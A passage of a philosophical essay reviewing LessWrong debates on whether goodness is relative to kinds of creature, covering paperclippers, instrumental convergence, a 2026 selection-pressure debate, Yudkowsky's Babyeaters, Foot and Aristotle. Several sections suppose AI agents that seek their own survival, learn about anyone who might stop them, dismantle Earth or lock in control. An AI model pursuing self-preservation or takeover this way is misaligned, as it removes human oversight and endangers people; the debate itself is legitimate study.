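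The argument would be that any creatures that arise naturally and last will value survival and knowledge, that both are really good, and that the creatures' future will therefore contain something good. Even if all of that is true, the same would hold for Yudkowsky's minds without boredom, because they survive and know enough to fill the universe with one endlessly repeated experience. Creatures can also survive and know things without friendship, music or jokes. entirelyuseless could reply that other creatures' goods are real goods even if humans don't care about them. That would challenge Yudkowsky's habit of judging worth by human standards, but not his prediction about what would disappear.

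The paperclipper raises a further difficulty, because it would pursue survival and knowledge without valuing either for its own sake. It has to go on existing to make as many paperclips as possible, and it has to know a great deal about metal, energy and anyone who might try to stop it. AI researchers call this tendency to pursue the same means whatever the final goal instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky can therefore agree that practically all intelligent creatures would seek survival and knowledge, and explain why without supposing that these are good for all of them.

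In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky applied the distinction between means and ends to evolution. An organism that cared only about reproducing would need no separate drive to eat, because it would know that starving organisms don't reproduce. It would stop eating fatty foods if it learned that they no longer helped it reproduce. It would also investigate the world without curiosity, as long as it knew that investigation tends to be useful. Natural selection instead gave humans the appetite and the curiosity without the reasoning behind them, so they want food and knowledge for their own sake.

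Aristotle begins the *Metaphysics* by saying that all human beings by nature desire to know, and his evidence is that they enjoy seeing things even when it is of no use to them. Entirelyuseless's argument requires this kind of desire for knowledge, and the paperclipper doesn't have it. Once it had used up all the other matter within reach, it would have reason to turn its own memory into paperclips. The claim that intelligent creatures value knowledge in all realistic conditions does not settle whether they value it as an end or only as a means.

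entirelyuseless could deny that paperclippers are realistic. A commenter on another LessWrong post, about the brain as a general learning machine, argued that they may be possible in principle but not feasible in practice. An intelligent machine would have to understand abstract ideas, including the claim that it would be good for it to stop making paperclips. If it heard this from someone whose previous hundred billion statements had all proved reliable, it would almost certainly believe the claim and stop. The commenter conceded that the machine might simply find the claim absurd.

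The same commenter thought that feasible machines would have simple goals, much simpler than making paperclips. The post's author agreed that paperclips would be a hard goal to specify, but said that "maximize knowledge" would probably be much easier and would probably produce a very dangerous agent. So even a machine that valued knowledge as an end might be a disaster for humans, for example by taking the Earth apart to build telescopes.

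entirelyuseless2 questioned whether an intelligent machine would be trying to achieve anything on that scale. Most of the time computers sit and compute, and greater intelligence would not necessarily change that. If so, a missing value need not lead to a universe full of one repeated experience. The prediction depends on what people build, since a machine that someone trains to pursue a goal won't sit idle. It also fits badly with the claim about survival. An intelligent computer that did nothing but compute would last only because people looked after it, and would be an intelligent thing that didn't value survival at all.

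### The 2026 debate over selection

In 2026 LessWrong users debated whether selection limits the goals that an artificial mind could keep, even if its makers could start it with almost any goal. The debate began with lumpenspace's *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026). Lumpenspace grants that AIs devoted to making paperclips are possible and that intelligence doesn't by itself produce human morality, but denies that we should expect a self-improving intelligence to stay devoted to a narrow goal it acquired in training. Lumpenspace argues that among agents that compete and persist, the advantage goes to those whose goals involve becoming more intelligent, keeping options open and understanding more of the world.

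The main argument is that a fixed goal such as making paperclips burdens the mind that holds it. "Paperclip" is a human-scale concept, so a mind that keeps revising its physics has to keep translating it into new terms. The mind must also keep paperclips as its final goal after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and refuse any improvement to itself that would put the goal at risk. A rival that wants intelligence for its own sake avoids most of these burdens. lumpenspace follows the philosopher Nick Land in thinking that, under selection, means become ends in themselves. Humans provide some weak evidence for this, since an urge to explore the next valley seems to have grown into a desire to map the cosmic microwave background.

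This somewhat strengthens entirelyuseless's case about artificial minds. A paperclipper could fail however it came into existence, though it would fail slowly, by losing to competitors, while the suicidal animal fails immediately, even without competition. The winning goals are also close to entirelyuseless's good of knowledge, with knowledge now valued as an end.

One critic objected that none of this bears on the orthogonality thesis, even in the strong form that Yudkowsky describes. The critic reads the thesis as a claim about which minds someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design, and says everyone accepts that competition makes some goals more likely than others. The critic seems right about the thesis, but the objection doesn't refute lumpenspace's forecast, which is a separate claim.

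One problem with the forecast is that a paperclipper could pursue intelligence while it had rivals and turn to paperclips afterwards. lumpenspace granted that agents can pursue intelligence without valuing it, but answered that this doesn't settle which motives would survive reflection and competition. Another commenter pointed to ants, which are enormously successful without being clever. Huge numbers of simple, fast-copying agents might likewise outcompete a few brilliant ones. lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing to control the future, and that if they were, humans could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

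lumpenspace treats lock-in as the strongest objection to the forecast. An agent with a stupid goal might need to win only once, because it could then prevent any further competition. The essay answers that a permanent ruler would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for threats it couldn't fully predict, all of which takes intelligence. No doubt it does, but a paperclipper would be glad to use intelligence for those purposes, so the answer doesn't show that its goal would change.

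The essay also discusses "Value is Fragile", where lumpenspace largely accepts that human values are fragile but doubts that all value is, since minds quite unlike ours might produce richer understanding, agency and beauty. A critic replied that intelligence can grow in endlessly many directions, and that lumpenspace had given no argument for valuing that growth regardless of what the resulting minds wanted. The critic thinks making humans more intelligent is good because it happens in human souls. lumpenspace thinks a real superintelligence might be completely indifferent to whether humans survive.

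lumpenspace names several findings that would count against the forecast. One would be that increasingly capable AI models keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world. Another would be that agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence. Experiments could look for both, and the results would bear on how varied the values of lasting minds can be. They would not test entirelyuseless's explanation, because in lumpenspace's argument the losing goals lose by being expensive to keep, whether or not they are bad.

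## What is good for aliens, and what "should" means

If different things are good for different creatures, something that horrifies humans might be good for another species. Yudkowsky had already invented such a species, and entirelyuseless had to address the example.

The Babyeaters in Yudkowsky's 2009 story "Three Worlds Collide" are crystalline, insect-like aliens who eat their own children, and their word for "good" translates as "to eat children". The children can think, suffer and feel terror. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that the aliens endorse the practice on reflection and kept it even once they could have changed it.

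Yudkowsky told readers that he had needed baby-eating aliens for the story and had worked out an evolutionary explanation afterwards. He thought an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade gave the explanation some support. According to him, when Wade selected beetles for living in small populations, the adults began eating eggs and larvae. Carlsmith doesn't see this result in the paper Yudkowsky cites.

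Bound-Up said of eating the children, "That's wrong, no matter who does it." On this view, the Babyeaters could agree that it is wrong and carry on, because they care instead about what is "baby-eater-ey", just as Bound-Up's elves care about the Christmas spirit. entirelyuseless disagreed, saying that a human who wanted to eat babies should be stopped because eating babies is bad for humans, but that for the Babyeaters "it is by stipulation good".

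Bound-Up suspected that "right" would then mean only "in harmony with any set of values", which would make the word useless. entirelyuseless answered that the values have to belong to a real kind of creature, and that no individual can make them up. These values are relative to the kind, but what is good for the kind is still an objective fact. For example, grapes can poison dogs but not people, whether or not the dog likes them.

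Aristotle makes a similar remark in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, though entirelyuseless didn't cite it. He says that what is healthy or good differs between humans and fish, while what is white or straight is always the same. The philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2013) also invoked Aristotle against Yudkowsky, and based morality on the biology of conscious social animals, including relevantly similar beings elsewhere in the universe. It is hard to decide which similarities are relevant, since the Babyeaters are conscious and social too.

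### Goals and debts

entirelyuseless thought Bound-Up was plainly misusing "should", like someone who calls a coat a hat. To say that I should do something is to say that I need to do it to attain my goal, and the word doesn't specify the goal. A paperclipper that thinks it should make paperclips therefore means by "should" exactly what people mean when they say they should not murder.

Bound-Up replied that this confuses "should" with feeling compelled. A drug that made someone want to kill people, like Yudkowsky's pill, wouldn't change what they should do, because "should" refers to one particular set of values. A paperclipper cares about what it "clipperould" do and needn't dispute any claim about what it should do. entirelyuseless answered that the compulsion comes from a goal, not from feelings, and that "ought" was originally the past tense of "owe". The etymology is correct, but it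 supports Bound-Up's position, since a debtor who doesn't want to repay a loan still owes the money.

The goal account fits some ordinary speech, as when we say that a poisoner should choose a poison with no taste. But it doesn't follow that he should poison anyone, and the drug example is about this second sense of "should".

entirelyuseless had the materials for an answer in the rule that an act is morally good only if it is good overall. A blue house with a red spot isn't a red house, and an act with something pleasant about it isn't thereby good to do. The drug changes what a man wants without changing what is good for human beings, so he still shouldn't kill. But this answer relies on his nature and not on whatever goal he has, so it gives up the simple account of "should". It also makes the paperclipper a harder case, because a machine can have a goal without obviously having a nature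 that makes the goal good for it.

Bound-Up's usage has its own difficulty. One commenter complained that the elves made things too easy by conceding that the Christmas spirit wasn't morality. Suppose instead that some dwarves have a rule that anyone who strikes a rich seam of ore must call the others to share it. They regard the rule as obligatory, and criticise and shun anyone who breaks it. The commenter argued that refusing to call this a moral system because the rule doesn't motivate humans is like saying that your mother isn't a mother because she isn't mine.

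A defender of Yudkowsky replied that separate words make it clear to newcomers that there are different self-consistent sets of values. entirelyuseless wanted general words as well as specific ones, so that people could speak both of morality and of human morality. This vocabulary seems better because it keeps all of Yudkowsky's distinctions and also lets us describe what the dwarves are doing, though it doesn't settle whether a Babyeater does anything wrong.

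In another LessWrong discussion, a critic suggested that a radically different agent could share the human concept of "ought", a standard independent of any mind, and disagree with humans about what it requires. The human and the Babyeater would then contradict each other, and at most one of them would be right. Neither side of the dispute under Bound-Up's post accepts this. Bound-Up thinks the two are talking about different things, while entirelyuseless thinks they mean the same thing by "should" but that what they should do differs.

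### Obligated and motivated

When pressed further, Bound-Up said that every possible creature and "every process of physics" should do what morality values, and also "spiritould" do what the Christmas spirit values, whether or not either fact moves them.

The commenter with the dwarves replied that this conflates obligation with motivation. People can want to do things they have no obligation to do, and they can have obligations they don't want to meet. If the two standards obligate everyone and conflict, then some acts are both obligatory and forbidden, even if humans feel moved by only one of them. The commenter thought it would make more sense to say that there are many moralities and that only the human one obligates humans. entirelyuseless called this "basically right" and said that the Babyeaters were moral by a different morality, and that it was nonsense to hold them to ours.

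Bound-Up could avoid the contradiction by denying that "spiritould" expresses an obligation. The word would then only state a fact about eggnog, which can't conflict with a duty. But Bound-Up would have to explain why one standard creates obligations and the others don't. Answering "because humans care about it" would describe human motivation without explaining the obligation.

In "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), the British philosopher Philippa Foot observed that the rules of etiquette apply to people who don't care about etiquette, but we don't suppose that this gives them a reason to obey. She argued that moral rules might be similar. An elf who agrees that it should feed the children but sees no reason to do so is much like the person Foot had in mind. Her argument helps to show that Bound-Up's position is coherent, but it also makes "wrong, no matter who does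 it" sound less impressive, because the Babyeaters might have no more reason to heed that verdict than people who don't care about etiquette have to follow its rules.

### Whether to stop them

entirelyuseless insisted that the disagreement with Yudkowsky was not only about words, because people who use words differently tend to end up doing different things. Yudkowsky would want to "stomp out baby-eater values from the cosmos", and entirelyuseless would not. A commenter replied that the two agreed about metaethics and simply had different values. entirelyuseless rejected this and maintained that they disagreed about metaethics as well.

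The commenter asked about gentler methods, such as giving the aliens fake babies. entirelyuseless would refuse this too unless the Babyeaters found it acceptable, and argues that their acceptance would prove that eating babies was never truly part of their values. But accepting a substitute doesn't prove this. Someone might happily switch to lab-grown meat even if ordinary meat had not been bad for them.

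entirelyuseless's refusal went well beyond the Babyeaters, to the whole "perverse idea" of optimizing the universe for human values. If nothing were good except what is good for humans, the idea would make sense. If every kind of creature has its own good, it looks more like a plan to run an entire forest for the benefit of the squirrels.

However, the theory of goodness doesn't by itself require anyone to leave the Babyeaters alone. Eating people may be good for a tiger, and villagers may still be right to shoot it. If an act is right for me when it is good for me overall, and stopping the Babyeaters would be good for humans, then humans should stop them. entirelyuseless reached a different conclusion partly because of personally valuing the fulfilment of sentient beings' fundamental desires, which entirelyuseless confirmed when asked. This is an ethical view that someone who shared Yudkowsky's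 metaethics could also hold, so the commenter was partly right. The metaethical dispute is about why species have the values they have, and entirelyuseless's answer was that reality is fundamentally good.

Carlsmith discusses a related attitude towards animals, aliens and AI systems, which he calls "gentleness". Leaving other creatures' values alone is easier when those creatures can't harm you, and he tempers his case for gentleness with the example of Timothy Treadwell, who tried to be gentle with bears and was eaten by one.

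### The children who plead

The Babyeaters' victims are other Babyeaters, so a rule of respecting each species' values doesn't determine whom to side with. A commenter asked entirelyuseless what reason there is to side with the Babyeaters who want to eat their thinking children rather than with the children, who don't want to die.

entirelyuseless's answer was that the children's desire isn't fundamental, meaning that it isn't rooted in their nature. A child who grew up and learned more about reality would say "it would have been right to eat me". Human adults also overrule children, and nobody objects when a parent stops a child from running into the street.

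The commenter asked whether entirelyuseless would help catch the children while they pleaded. entirelyuseless admitted being less interested in the good of aliens than in the good of humans, but said yes, given Yudkowsky's stipulations. The commenter also asked why the desire the child will one day have should count for more than the desire the adult used to have. entirelyuseless replied that the adult has changed its mind as well as its desires by growing up normally. For entirelyuseless, what matters is whose opinion is correct, and in this story it is as reasonable to believe Babyeater adults as human adults.

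The comparison with the street fails on the important point of who benefits. A parent who grabs a child at the kerb protects that child, but eating a child benefits at most the parents or the species. "Good for Babyeaters" therefore covers both the child's good and the good of the parents or species. These conflict here, and entirelyuseless gave no reason for ranking the child's good lower.

The adults' testimony is also weak evidence. Every adult who approves of the practice survived it as a child, and most have since eaten children themselves, which gives them a strong motive to believe they were right. A commenter on the blog post *In Praise of Baby-Eating* made roughly this complaint, that the Babyeaters rationalise and can't think objectively about their morality. Yudkowsky stipulated that they endorse the practice on reflection, but they could do so sincerely and still be poor judges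 of it.

entirelyuseless's other response was to call the case contrived. If every creature has a fundamental desire to stay alive, then the story is simply false. entirelyuseless thought such values most likely couldn't evolve, and that a species on its way to developing reason would come to find baby-eating unusual and wrong, as humans find cannibalism. Something like the conflict does occur between people and the animals they eat, and there entirelyuseless would change neither side's values. It probably couldn't occur between two intelligent species, "if only for economic reasons".

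This fairly defends the claim that species which actually exist have fundamentally good values, since an imaginary species is no counterexample to it. But entirelyuseless also made a claim about what "good" means, and that has to cover imaginary cases, because we can sensibly ask whether it would be wrong to torture a dragon. To entirelyuseless's credit, the answer about the children addressed the question directly and was the one the theory seemed to require. Anyone who finds that answer unacceptable has a reason to doubt the theory, however unlikely Babyeaters are.

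The defence also depends on nothing similar happening among humans. Adults who were beaten at school often say it did them good, and many support beating the next generation. If the settled opinion of adults determines what is good for their species, these people may be right. Otherwise, we need another way to find out what is good for a species, and that method might count against the Babyeaters.

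### A rational species with a vicious nature

Other Aristotelians face the same problem. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot moved away from her earlier view and argued that moral evaluation has the same structure as our evaluation of plants and animals. An oak needs deep roots, so an oak with shallow ones is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that shares the meal without joining the hunt is defective. Similarly, humans need to rely on each other's promises, so a person who breaks them carelessly is defective as a human being.

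Applied mechanically, Foot's account would favour the Babyeaters. In Yudkowsky's story their ancestors had more young than they could feed, and eating most of them kept the group alive. A parent who hid its children from the others would resemble the wolf that doesn't hunt. But Foot based goodness on the part a trait plays in the life of a species, whereas entirelyuseless based it on desires or on tendencies in general. She also thought that reason makes a great difference to that life, because humans can ask what they have reason to do. John McDowell, writing about her work in the 1990s, imagined a wolf that acquires reason and could wonder why it should bother to hunt with the pack. The fact that wolves need to hunt together wouldn't by itself answer the question. A reasoning Babyeater could likewise ask why its children should be eaten, particularly once it had contraception.

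This gives a neo-Aristotelian some room to criticise the practice, but only if reason can favour the children. Ross (2024) raised this difficulty in a philosophy forum post, *Devil Species Rejoinder to Aristotelian Ethics*. He imagined a rational species whose nature is opposed to justice and altruism, and asked whether Aristotle would have to call its members good only when they were unjust. He had looked for an argument that rationality requires justice but hadn't found a good one.

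One participant replied that Aristotle's ethics concerns the human good, not that of imaginary devils. That is true of Aristotle, but it doesn't help entirelyuseless, who wanted an account covering every kind of creature. Another participant, Count Timothy von Icarus, argued that evil is a lack of being, so no creature could have it as its end, and that any rational creature would be better off with prudence and courage. Ross answered that his devils needn't pursue evil for its own sake, since they would pursue their own well-being at the expense of others. This seems right, and it fits the Babyeaters, who eat their children for the sake of something they consider good and would only get better at it if they had more prudence and courage.

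Count Timothy also offered a more ambitious answer, drawn from Aristotle. Aristotle held that natural things strive to realise their forms and imitate God in doing so, which means their natures aren't arbitrary. He also held that contemplation is the highest good for any rational creature. If he was right, perhaps no species could have a wholly vicious nature, but whether he was right depends on what reality is like at the deepest level.

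### Azathoth

The commenter who brought up Azathoth was attacking this assumption. If Lovecraft's god were the ground of reality, the commenter argued, entirelyuseless would have no objective criterion for denying that Azathoth's dictates were moral. Finding fault with them would require moral criteria from somewhere else. The commenter thought that even Nyarlathotep, another being in Lovecraft's stories, should follow morality and not his alien god.

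The commenter also called Aquinas's theology "an ugly vulgarization of Aristotle's". entirelyuseless took the whole comment as an attempt to insult and declined to discuss it. The irritation is understandable, but the objection deserved an answer. The Thomist account of evil as a lack would rule Azathoth out, but only by using "good" in a sense that implies nothing about how the source of being treats anyone. Carlsmith observes that nearly everyone agrees there is some ultimate reality, but spiritual people see it as sacred, secular people as neutral, and pessimists and "Lovecraftians" perhaps as horrifying. The fact that it is real doesn't settle which of them is right.

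entirelyuseless had a better reply available in the account of what is good for a kind. Serving Azathoth would be good for humans only if it suited human nature, and being driven mad by a monster presumably doesn't. That would let a human refuse, though Nyarlathotep might have to obey. But the reply works equally well whether reality is good, indifferent or monstrous, so anyone who relies on it no longer needs the claim that reality is fundamentally good.
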